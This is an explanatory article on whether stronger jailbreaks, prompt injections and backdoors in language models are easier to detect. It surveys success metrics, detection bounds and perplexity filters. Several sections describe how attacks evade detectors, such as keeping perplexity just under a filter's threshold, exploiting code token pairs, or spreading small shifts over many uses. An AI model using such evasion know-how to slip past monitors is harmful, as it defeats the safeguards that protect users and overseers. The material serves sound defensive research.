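# Are stronger backdoors and jailbreaks easier to detect?

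## What makes an attack strong, and what makes it detectable?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them further to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Attackers try to get around that training or turn the model against its user. Research on these attacks focuses on jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors. Defenders look for traces of these attacks in prompts, training data, the model's internal numbers and its answers.

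If stronger attacks were easier to detect, defenders would have an advantage, because an attacker would have to give up some damage to stay hidden. It is hard to tell whether they are, because researchers measure an attack's strength in at least five ways and its detectability in at least four, and an attack can score high on one measure and low on another.

### Three attacks

A jailbreak is an input written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it should refuse. If a chatbot refuses to write insults, for example, a user might get one as dialogue by asking for a comedy scene in which a rude duke greets his neighbour. In the general definition given in *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker transforms a request the model would refuse into a different prompt, and succeeds if the answer fulfils the original request. The attacker is the user, who acts while the model is running.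 Some attackers see only the model's answers. Others have a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate which changes to a prompt will help.

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data that a model reads, meant to replace the user's instruction. Here the attacker is a third party rather than the user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise reviews of a kettle, and one reviewer might include a line telling the assistant to spell its answer backwards. The injection works if the assistant obeys. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes an attacker who can write the text of a review, an email, a calendar entry or a table cell but cannot alter the user's request, the model or the detector that screens incoming text.

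A backdoor is a change planted in a model that makes it misbehave only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that labels texts as positive or negative. It works normally until a text contains a certain meaningless two-letter string, and then it returns "negative" regardless of the text's sentiment. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the model while it is being made. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) lists the routes: poisoning the training data, altering the training procedure, or changing the weights directly. The attacker may do this months before anyone uses the model, and someone must later supply the trigger, so a defender has two chances to detect the attack, once when the backdoor is planted and again when it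 is triggered.

### What counts as strong

The usual measure of an attack's strength is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, as scored by a stated judge. Xu and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of jailbreaking and found that 20 relied on it alone.

A success can be worthless, though. A model may drop its refusal and then produce something vague or wrong. StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme for jailbreak answers, therefore grades the quality of the answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the score as

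z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. A refusal scores zero. An answer with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625.

Attacks also differ in reach, meaning how many requests and models they work on. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested a jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewording the request. They ran it on 100 requests under nine settings against Mistral-7B, a model from 2023. The best setting succeeded on 69% of the requests and the average setting on 39.7%, but 88% of the requests succeeded under at least one setting. The spread was wider for an attack that encodes the request in a cipher, which they ran under 36 settings. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average on 16%, but every request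 succeeded under at least one. Which figure counts as the attack's strength depends on how many settings the attacker can try. To measure reach across models, Xu and colleagues use a transfer ratio, which is the success rate on a new model divided by the rate on the model against which the attacker built the prompts.

A backdoor's strength also depends on whether it persists, because people who adopt a model often train it further. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) measures success at release and again after two rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. One method showed 91% persistence in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (2024), which has half a billion parameters, but 4% in a version three times the size. Another method persisted better in larger models but succeeded only about half the time.

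Finally, an attack may count as strong because it needs few calls to the target model. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, give each success a value of 1 and subtract 0.2 × (K/N)², where K is the number of extra calls and N is the most the attacker may make. On Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, this penalty lowered the score from 54% to about 45% for an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request, while an attack that needs a single call kept its full score. Menon and Cheng justify the penalty by arguing that every extra call gives a monitoring system another chance to notice the attack. That reasoning holds when the attacker works through a company's service, but not when the attacker runs the search on a private copy of the model and sends only the finished prompt. Menon and Cheng also chose the 0.2 without basing it on a measured risk of detection.

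### Why success rates from different papers rarely compare

The benchmark study by Nguyen and colleagues, from October 2026, shows that the measured success rate of the same attack can vary widely with the judge. They ran eight jailbreaks against three open models, two of them from 2023, on 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers with three automatic judges. The first judge counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and the third is a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase matcher, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the StrongREJECT judge. This attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. When the researchers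 read one model's answers to it, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The classifier was stricter than the StrongREJECT judge on another attack, built on nested fiction, which scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT judge.

The number of tries matters as much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works one time in a hundred reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. In the same study, a rewriting attack beat the nested-fiction attack by 64% to 32% under the original rules. The researchers then limited both to five answers per request, which also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, and the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%. Repeated tries can also produce a high success rate without any attack. Sending each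 of the 50 requests unaltered to Llama 2 (2023) 100 times gave success rates of 100%, 80% and 50% under the three judges, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same fault in published work. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its method and 31% for a rival, but the first figure came from the best of 392 answers per request and the second from a single answer. They also show how judging errors distort reported rates. If a judge recognises a share t of true successes and wrongly passes a share f of failures, the expected reported rate is tα + f(1 − α), where α is the true rate. In their example, two systems with a true rate of 50% have reported rates of 60% and 46%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both.

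Such errors are common. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judges on the same human-labelled answers. On one dataset, the best judge agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. On a second dataset, which contained no outright refusals, humans had labelled as failures about 35% of the answers that another judge counted as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish appended to a request may make a model give confused answers that judges wrongly count as successes. Gibberish is also the easiest kind of text for a filter to detect. Inaccurate judging could therefore make stronger attacks seem easier to detect even if they aren't.

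### Detectable by whom?

Human readers notice words and sentences that seem out of place. Early backdoor triggers often stood out in this way, but *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a later shift toward triggers that blend into ordinary requests. Poisoned training examples are also harder to catch by manual inspection when they keep their correct labels, according to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025). Because human review is slow, researchers sometimes use a model instead. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), GPT-4 rates how well a possible trigger blends into a query on a scale from 1 to 5, considering fluency, relevance and position. Its ratings may differ from a person's.

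A statistical filter applies a fixed measurement, most often perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is under a language model. Other detectors use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, or related internal signals. The two approaches can give opposite results on the same attack. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested both on twelve families of jailbreak against four models from 2023 and 2024, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts. One family appends an optimised string to the request. On three of the models, a perplexity filter caught every prompt in that family, while four detectors that use internal signals caught at most 0.2%. Averaged over all twelve families, however, the perplexity filter caught 9% to 17% of prompts, depending on the model.

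How well a trained classifier detects attacks depends heavily on the examples it learned from. Liu compared fifteen such classifiers on prompt injections. One caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark and 2.1% in another, at the same rate of false alarms. Its training data included 1,116 complete inputs from the first benchmark.

An auditor looking for a backdoor may have the model but never have seen the trigger. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that checks of the model's output fail for such an auditor, while direct queries expose the backdoor to one who knows the trigger. Most studies use an easier test of stealth. They usually check that the model behaves well on clean test data and that the poisoned examples look natural, according to *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), and seldom consider a defender who actively screens models. Tajalli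 and colleagues, who work on image classifiers, distinguish true stealth, which nobody can observe directly, from the measurable traces an attack leaves in the input, the model's internal features and its weights. They found that attacks that left small traces in one of these places often left large ones in another.

### Recall and false alarms

A detector that outputs a score flags every case that scores above a chosen threshold. Its recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The figures below are invented, for one detector tested on 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts.

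| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 of 100 | 90% | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Middle | 60 of 100 | 60% | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| High | 15 of 100 | 15% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |

This detector's recall is 60% at a 5% false positive rate and 15% at a 1% false positive rate. Two detectors, or two attacks, can be compared fairly if the false positive rate is the same for both. That rate should be low, since harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks in real use.

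Many papers instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes this measure of ranking from the decision a working detector has to make, which is whether to allow or block each prompt under a limit on false positives. Tehabsim and colleagues found that on Llama 2, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for the appended-string jailbreak but caught only 11.4% of it at a threshold set for 5% false positives. When they let the actual false positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6%, the detector caught all of it. Most of the attack's scores were just below the original threshold, so whether it counts as detectable depends on about two percentage points of false positives.

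### Two claims that sound alike

"Stronger attacks are easier to detect" can mean that, across a population of jailbreaks or backdoors, detectors most often flag those with the highest success rates. It can also mean that a single attack succeeds less often, produces worse answers or takes more computing effort when it has to evade a detector.

Suppose attack A succeeds 80% of the time but a filter catches nearly all of it, while attack B succeeds 30% of the time and evades the filter. The stronger attack is easier to detect here, but perhaps nobody tried to hide it. If a small revision lets A evade the filter and still succeed 78% of the time, the defender can't rely on strong attacks being easier to detect. If the revised A succeeds only 20% of the time, the filter provides real protection, even though some attacks still get through.

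Tajalli and colleagues warn that their ten backdoors assume different degrees of access to the model, so they don't treat the results as a ranking. They also caution that an attack can be hard to detect simply because it barely works. With one backdoor on one image dataset, altering 5% of the training examples gave 73.6% success and a score of 1.34 for how far triggered images stood apart from ordinary ones inside the model. When only 0.3% of the examples were altered, success fell to 1% and the score to 0.04.

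An attacker can study a detector before choosing an attack, so a defender needs to know how much success an attack loses when it is designed to evade detection. Most detection figures do not measure this loss. Tehabsim and colleagues tested published jailbreaks from an attacker who makes no effort to evade, and Liu calls the measured detection rates upper bounds for the same reason. Measuring the loss requires an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the detector. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sets up such a test for jailbreaks by searching for prompts that both succeed and evade detection, with a single weight setting the balance between the two. For backdoors, *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) at least reports success, persistence and recall at a 5% false positive rate separately. A fair test must also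 use the same requests, judge and number of attempts for the evasive and non-evasive versions of the attack, because changing the judge or the number of attempts can shift the success rate by tens of percentage points even without a detector.

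## Why would a stronger attack be easier to detect?

An attack that changes what a model does must differ from ordinary use in some way, and a bigger change in behaviour seems to need a bigger difference. A theorem confirms part of this intuition by setting a minimum distance between successful attacks and ordinary prompts, which rises with the success rate. A defender may still be unable to use that distance, because a difference can exist without anyone knowing how to find it.

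### A limit on every detector

Suppose attack prompts come from one probability distribution and ordinary prompts from another. However sophisticated a detector is, it amounts to a set of prompts that it flags, and its recall and false positive rate are the probabilities that the two distributions give to that set. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event, including the event of landing in that set. It follows that

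recall − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no prompt can come from both. At a distance of 0.3, a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches at most 31% of attacks. Deciding partly at random doesn't raise this limit, since a random detector's results are an average of those of fixed detectors. A detector that flags every prompt more probable under the attack distribution than under the ordinary one achieves the largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate.

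So far this helps the attacker, who is safe if the distance is small. The defender needs a reason why it can't be small.

### From harmful answers back to prompts

*Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) includes a lemma that applying the same function to draws from two distributions never increases the total variation distance between them, even if the function is partly random. A language model with fixed weights and settings is such a function, so the distributions of its answers to attacks and to ordinary prompts can be no further apart than the distributions of the prompts themselves.

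If an attack's prompts produce harm 90% of the time, and ordinary prompts do so 0.1% of the time on the same model, the distance between the two distributions of answers is at least 0.9 − 0.001 = 0.899. The distance between the two sets of prompts must also be at least 0.899. In general, the minimum distance is s − b, where s is the attack's success rate and b is the rate of harm from ordinary prompts. With the same b, an attack that works 30% of the time could have a distance as low as 0.299.

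This argument assumes nothing about how the model or the attack works, but the input must include everything the attacker can alter. For a prompt injection, that includes the emails and web pages the assistant reads. The result also depends on which inputs the attack is compared with. Few users ask about weapons, so jailbreaks that do differ from ordinary traffic in subject as well as disguise, and some of the 0.899 may reflect only the subject. When the same attack is compared with plainly worded harmful requests, of which the model answers perhaps 5%, the minimum distance is 0.85.

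The theorem rules out only an attack that is both highly successful and statistically close to ordinary use. It doesn't limit how much a weak attack can differ from ordinary prompts. A string of gibberish that never works can differ from them almost completely, so the theorem doesn't imply that ranking attacks by success would also rank them by detectability.

### Why the guarantee does not supply a detector

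The proof suggests a detector that runs a private copy of the model on each prompt and flags the prompt if the answer is harmful. In the example, this catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) uses the same idea to prove a general version of the inequality. Someone who has the input can always process it first and then apply whatever rule they would have used on the output. The proof also covers restrictions on the decisions a rule leads to, such as a 1% cap on false positives. Under that cap, the best possible recall for someone who sees the prompts is therefore at least as high as for someone who sees only the answers.

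This ideal detector has to recognise harm, which is an unsolved problem. Nguyen and colleagues compared judges and found that they gave widely different success rates for the same jailbreak. A defender with a reliable judge of harm that takes little compute could check each answer before releasing it and would hardly need to study prompts. Without such a judge, the defender can't build a good detector, even knowing that one exists.

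The other obstacle is computing time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that a prompt filter is useful only if it needs much less computation than the model it protects. They prove that for some models no such filter can distinguish prompts that produce harm from innocent ones. The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long computation to solve. A model that runs long enough can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction inside, while a fast filter can't tell that there is an instruction. Ball and colleagues built their model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. The result is compatible with a total variation distance near 1, because that distance doesn't depend on how long a detector needs to find the difference.

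*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) explains the conflict with the example of an intercepted coded message. In classical information theory, the message contains the enemy's plans in full, since unlimited computation would reveal them. For an observer with limited computation, decoding creates usable information, so the rule that processing never adds information no longer holds. The same can happen with a jailbreak written in cipher. A fast filter can't decipher the input, but if the model answers in plain English, the output is easier to judge. Checking the output doesn't always work, however. Ball and colleagues also construct harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

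### An auditor who never sees the trigger

The argument also assumes that the defender observes the cases in which the attack acts, which someone auditing a backdoored model usually doesn't. Suppose a clean model and a backdoored one behave identically on every input without the trigger. If the auditor tests only such inputs, the distance between the two models' observed behaviour is zero, and no behavioural test beats guessing, even if the backdoor works every time the trigger appears.

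Testing random inputs is unlikely to reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one input in a million contains the trigger and the auditor tries 10,000 inputs, the chance of finding it is about 1%. Recall can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most one percentage point. In all 20 neural network experiments in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (2021), a planted change did not activate on any input in the verification set but did activate on its trigger. An auditor who can inspect the weights has more information, although cryptographers have designed backdoors that are hard to find in the weights too.

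### Small shifts and repeated use

This example shows how recall depends on how far an attack raises a detector's scores. Suppose the detector scores each prompt, and scores for ordinary prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a 1% false positive rate. Suppose also that an attack raises the mean score without changing the standard deviation.

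| Attack | Total variation distance | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One use, shift of 3 | 0.87 | 75% |
| One use, shift of 1.5 | 0.55 | 20% |
| Four uses, shift of 1.5 each, judged together | 0.87 | 75% |
| Ten uses, shift of 1.5 each, judged together | 0.98 | 99% |

Halving the shift cuts recall by much more than half. Even a sizeable distance can have little practical value. In the second row, the detector achieves the full gap of 0.55 only at a threshold of 0.75, where it catches 77% of attacks but also flags 23% of ordinary prompts, which is more false alarms than most services could tolerate.

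Repeated attacks are easier to detect because the defender can combine their scores. Adding up ten independent scores increases the shift tenfold but the random variation only by the square root of ten, so the total lies 4.74 standard deviations from normal. Judging the ten prompts one at a time works less well. At least one of the ten attacks would cross the threshold about 90% of the time, but at least one of ten ordinary prompts would also cross it about 10% of the time.

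The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this accumulation. It is the average, over attack cases, of the logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probability under attack and its probability under normal conditions. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it equals half the square of the shift, so a shift of 3 gives 4.5 and a shift of 1.5 gives 1.125. Divergences from independent observations add up, so four uses with a shift of 1.5 are as detectable as one use with a shift of 3.

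If damage is proportional to the shift, those four smaller uses do twice the damage of the single large one. Spreading an attack over smaller uses therefore helps an attacker whose damage accumulates, such as one who tilts an assistant's product recommendations slightly in each conversation. It helps less if the attacker wants one complete answer to one forbidden question. Combining scores across uses helps the defender only if they know which uses belong together and the uses are independent. If an attacker sends the same prompt ten times and the score depends only on its wording, all ten scores are identical and recall stays at 20%.

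### Directions the detector does not watch

In the example so far, whatever makes the attack effective also raises the score. Suppose instead that ordinary use varies independently in two directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the detector measures only the first. It catches a shift of 3 in the first direction 75% of the time, but catches the same shift in the second only 1% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. If both shifts do the same harm, the attacker can choose the second and no longer has to trade strength for stealth.

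The tension between strength and stealth doesn't return if harm depends only partly on what the detector measures. Suppose harm equals 0.8 times the shift in the direction the detector measures plus 0.6 times the shift in a second direction. The smallest change that produces a harm of 3 is a shift of 2.4 in the first direction and 1.8 in the second, and the detector catches it 53% of the time. A shift of 5 in the second direction alone produces the same harm. This attack is larger overall, but it doesn't shift the first direction, which is all the detector measures. The tension holds only if harm depends entirely on what the detector measures, or if something stops the attacker from making large changes elsewhere.

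An attack is harder to detect when the defender doesn't know which direction to watch. Suppose a detector measures 1,000 independent directions and adds up the squared deviations. A shift of 3 standard deviations in one direction raises recall from 1% to only about 1.7%, because random variation in the other 999 obscures it. The defender has to know roughly where harm shows up in a model's activations, and researchers hope to learn this by training probes on them.

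### Tradeoffs proved in control theory

Engineers who study attacks on power grids and industrial plants have proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker who stays hidden can do only limited damage. The main result is in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, by Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017). In the paper's model, a controller steers a physical process and estimates its state from noisy sensor readings. An attacker replaces the controller's commands, and the controller can use any method to check the readings for an attack.

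Bai and colleagues grade stealth by a number ε. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps its miss rate below a fixed level can make its false alarm probability shrink faster than about e^(−εk) as the number of readings k grows. This requires the KL divergence between attacked and normal readings to be at most ε per reading in the long run. They measure damage as the extra squared error in the controller's predictions, relative to the normal variance of the gap between prediction and reading. With a single sensor, the damage is at most r, where

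r − ln(1 + r) = 2ε

At ε = 0 the damage is zero, so a perfectly stealthy attack achieves nothing. At ε = 0.1 the maximum damage is 0.77, and a good detector would need roughly 140 readings to reduce its false alarm probability to one in a million. At ε = 0.001 the maximum damage is 0.065, and the detector would need about 14,000 readings. Making the attack a hundred times stealthier therefore reduces its maximum damage by about a factor of twelve. Bai and colleagues show that an attack can reach this maximum exactly for a broad class of systems, so no better guarantee is possible for those systems.

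Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, turn the question round and ask how little divergence an attacker can get away with while disturbing the state by a required amount D. They study a stable system with one state and one sensor. In the simplest case, where successive readings are uncorrelated, their formula reduces to the same expression:

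minimum KL divergence per reading = ½ [r − ln(1 + r)], with r = c²D/σ²

Here σ² is the normal variance of the readings and c is how strongly the sensor responds to the state. When D and σ² are both 1, a sensor with c = 1 gives a divergence of 0.153. For the same disturbance, a sensor with c = 0.1 gives 0.000025, about 6,000 times less. Fang and Zhu attribute the tradeoff to the correlation between state and output, and the tradeoff disappears as c approaches zero.

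*Stealth Attacks on the Smart Grid* (2018) represents the attacker's choice as a single weight on avoiding detection. A higher weight makes detection less likely but leaves the grid's operator with more of the information the attacker wanted to deny them.

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, drop the assumption of linearity. They study Markov decision processes, a general model of step-by-step choices in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. An attacker who substitutes other actions can reduce the victim's long-run reward by at most

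2γR/(1 − γ)² × the largest total variation distance between the outcomes of two actions

where R is the largest reward per step and γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 180, while the victim's total reward can't exceed 10. The bound therefore restricts the attacker only when the distance is below about 0.056. In a simulated warehouse, Russo and Proutiere found that two attacks with similar damage differed about threefold in how long they took to detect. The one that was easier to detect had simply kept each change small, so a small change isn't automatically a stealthy one.

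### What fails for language models

The result by Bai and colleagues assumes a linear system, where effects are proportional to their causes and add up. Language models aren't linear, and changing a few words can turn a refusal into full compliance. The result also assumes Gaussian noise and a known distribution of normal readings. The distribution of ordinary prompts has no known formula, and it changes as users find new uses for a model. A defender can only estimate it from past traffic, so a harmless prompt of a new kind may look as unusual as an attack.

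Bai and colleagues make two further assumptions that ensure an attack with an effect also leaves a trace. They consider only systems without "invariant zeros", which excludes attacks that change the system's state without changing the sensor readings. They also measure damage as error in predicted sensor readings, so a disturbance that the sensors could never register wouldn't count as damage. Neither assumption carries over to a perplexity filter on a chatbot, because two equally fluent prompts can ask for very different things, and the filter doesn't measure the harm an answer causes. The long-run definition of stealth also fits jailbreaks poorly, since a jailbreaker may need only one success and can stop before the evidence builds up.

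The total variation argument still holds because it requires none of this, but it doesn't establish how fast damage must fall as stealth rises. Two papers have tried to prove a more specific tradeoff for language models. *The Great Contradiction Showdown* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that read both text and images. It applies Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess a hidden message from incomplete information. If the attacker wants one of 1,024 equally likely responses, specifying it takes 10 bits, and a prompt that carries only 4 bits about it must fail at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 50% of the time.

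That part is sound, but carrying information about the desired response doesn't necessarily make an attack visible to a detector. Kao and colleagues connect the two by claiming that the information is smallest when both parts of an image or text have equal entropy, a measure of randomness. This isn't always true. The two halves of a printed page can have the same entropy whatever instructions are printed on it. Their detector may still catch crude image attacks, but the theorem doesn't show that effective attacks must be visible to it.

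Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, link an attack's effect more closely to the trace it leaves. A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills in the words over many steps, in flexible order. Bach and colleagues track the balance between words typical of refusal and words typical of compliance. They prove that shifting this balance from a margin of δ on the refusing side to the same margin on the complying side requires a minimum amount of movement in the model's word probabilities, and that this minimum grows with δ². Their detector estimates this movement and also checks the balance before the first word appears.

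Bach and colleagues tested the idea by varying the settings of known attacks. On the model LLaDA-8B, weakening one attack to its lowest setting reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.53, close to chance, but the model then produced only broken fragments. The settings that reliably produced harmful answers scored between 0.90 and 0.95. The theory predicts this pattern, though its proof covers the balance of certain words, a stand-in for harm. The proof also does not cover attacks that begin on the complying side, since these have no barrier to cross. One of the tested attacks looked more harmless than ordinary prompts at the first check, and the detector caught it only by its later movement. The researchers did not test an attacker who optimises directly against the detector, an experiment they say would most strengthen their case.

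## Do stronger jailbreak prompts read less like ordinary text?

As of 2026, some of the most successful jailbreaks have perplexities typical of ordinary text. In 2023 and 2024, the attacks that worked most often appended gibberish to a request, and perplexity filters, which flag text that a language model rates as improbable, could block nearly all of them. Strings found by automated search to break a model's training rarely looked like anything a person would write. This became less true once attackers took the filters into account, and researchers have tested attackers who optimise directly against them.

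### How a perplexity filter works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) ]

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0025, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0025, or about 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. Replacing the last token with one that has a probability of 0.00001 raises the perplexity to about 53.

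The simplest filter flags a prompt if its overall perplexity exceeds a threshold, but ordinary text around a stretch of gibberish brings down the score. For example, if 90 tokens of a 100-token prompt each have a probability of 1 in 10 and a run of ten each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 20. A sliding-window filter instead scores every run of a fixed length, such as ten tokens, and keeps the highest score, which here is 10,000. However, a longer harmless prompt is more likely to contain an odd stretch, such as a serial number or a line of code, that could trigger the filter.

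The probabilities can come from the model under attack, from a smaller model such as GPT-2 (2019), or from a table of how often tokens occur together.

### The filters of 2023

The first filters were a response to GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a 2023 attack that uses a model's weights to search for a string to append to a request. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 such prompts and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases, often containing code, mathematics, misspellings or other languages. Since GCG prompts are long, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. On test data it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks, but none of 23 human-written jailbreaks.

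Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on five small open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in a standard collection. Without a filter, GCG succeeded 96% of the time on one model. The whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of GCG prompts, and the windowed filter let through none.

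Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the search aimed both to overcome the model's safety training and to keep perplexity low. With a small weight on perplexity, the attack nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% of prompts passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the attack worked less often than the plain request alone. They concluded that evading the filter would compromise the attack, but said better search methods might change this.

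In one of their results, though, the stronger attack was harder to detect. Shortening the appended string from twenty tokens to ten raised the average success rate from 32% to 52%, and also raised the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. The filters also flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions on average, a rate Jain and colleagues considered too high for blocking flagged prompts outright.

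### What attackers lost by adapting

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, put the belief that evasion cripples an attack to a much harder test. Their filter uses no neural network. They counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and Reddit posts. The probability of a token is the number of times its pair occurs divided by the number of times the first token occurs, with one added to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. The filter slides a window of eight tokens over the prompt and combines the seven pairs in it:

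window perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

Using longer sequences than pairs made the filter worse, because many longer sequences in perfectly normal text never occur in the training data.

The perplexity threshold of 38,276 is very lenient and passes 99.9% of real text. A model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same chance would assign any text a perplexity of 32,000, so the filter blocks only windows that the word-pair table rates as less likely than that model would.

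Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on 300 harmful requests against ten models from 2023 and 2024. GCG and PRS search for an effective string without regard to how it reads. PRS finds its string by random search and places it with the request inside a hand-written template. AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST aim for fluent text from the start. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording the request. The judge was a classifier that agreed with human labels on 92% of 2,000 answers. In the adaptive versions, each attack kept only candidates that passed the filter.

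| Attack | Success with no filter | With filter, attack unchanged | With filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| GCG | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

These are averages over the ten models. (The paper prints 0.09 for unchanged GCG with the filter, but that is the sum of the ten rates. Their mean is about 0.01.)

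The results for unchanged attacks alone make strong jailbreaks look easier to detect than they are. The filter stopped the strongest unchanged attack completely and barely affected the two weakest. But PRS's success rate fell by only seven percentage points when it had to evade the filter, and it was still more than four times as successful as the best attack designed to be fluent. Some of that success may come from its template, which already reads like ordinary text.

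The success rate of PRS fell from 0.82 to 0.63 on Llama2-7b and from 0.97 to 0.96 on Llama3.1-8b.

PRS got past the filter with prompts that were still not fluent. On Llama2-7b, the median word-pair perplexity of its prompts fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the filter's threshold. The adapted strings consist largely of English words in an order that makes no sense. Boreiko and colleagues also traced the sources of the token pairs and found that the adapted optimised attacks relied on pairs from computer code for most models. A filter has to allow such pairs because people often paste code into chatbots.

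### What a stricter filter costs

If the attacker will always go right up to the threshold, the defender can lower it. Boreiko and colleagues tried this on Llama2-7b with the first 50 requests. PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time against a filter that passes 99.9% of real text. When they tightened the filter to pass only 95% of real text, the attack succeeded about 25% of the time at most. On this model, at least, the attack works much less often when it has to evade the filter.

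A filter that passes 95% of real text also flags about one ordinary piece in twenty, which would be a nuisance on any busy service. The 25% figure probably overstates what a strict filter would achieve on other models, because Llama2-7b is the model on which the adapted PRS attack lost the most under the lenient threshold. Boreiko and colleagues (2024) sent prompts built against Llama2-7b at various thresholds to six other models, including GPT-4o. Success stayed high on most of them, even at the strict settings.

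Search methods have also improved. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) still reports the older pattern for four existing attacks tested under a windowed filter. The three that ignore fluency drop to 0% success, while the one that includes a fluency term keeps 26%. The optimised attack in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) produces much more ordinary text, with average prompt perplexities between 44 and 105 on four models from 2023 and 2024. Filter thresholds set to reject 10% of 5,000 real chat requests ranged from 245 to 536, so even a filter that strict would pass a typical prompt from this attack. These figures are for whole prompts, though, and a windowed filter might find a stretch with higher perplexity.

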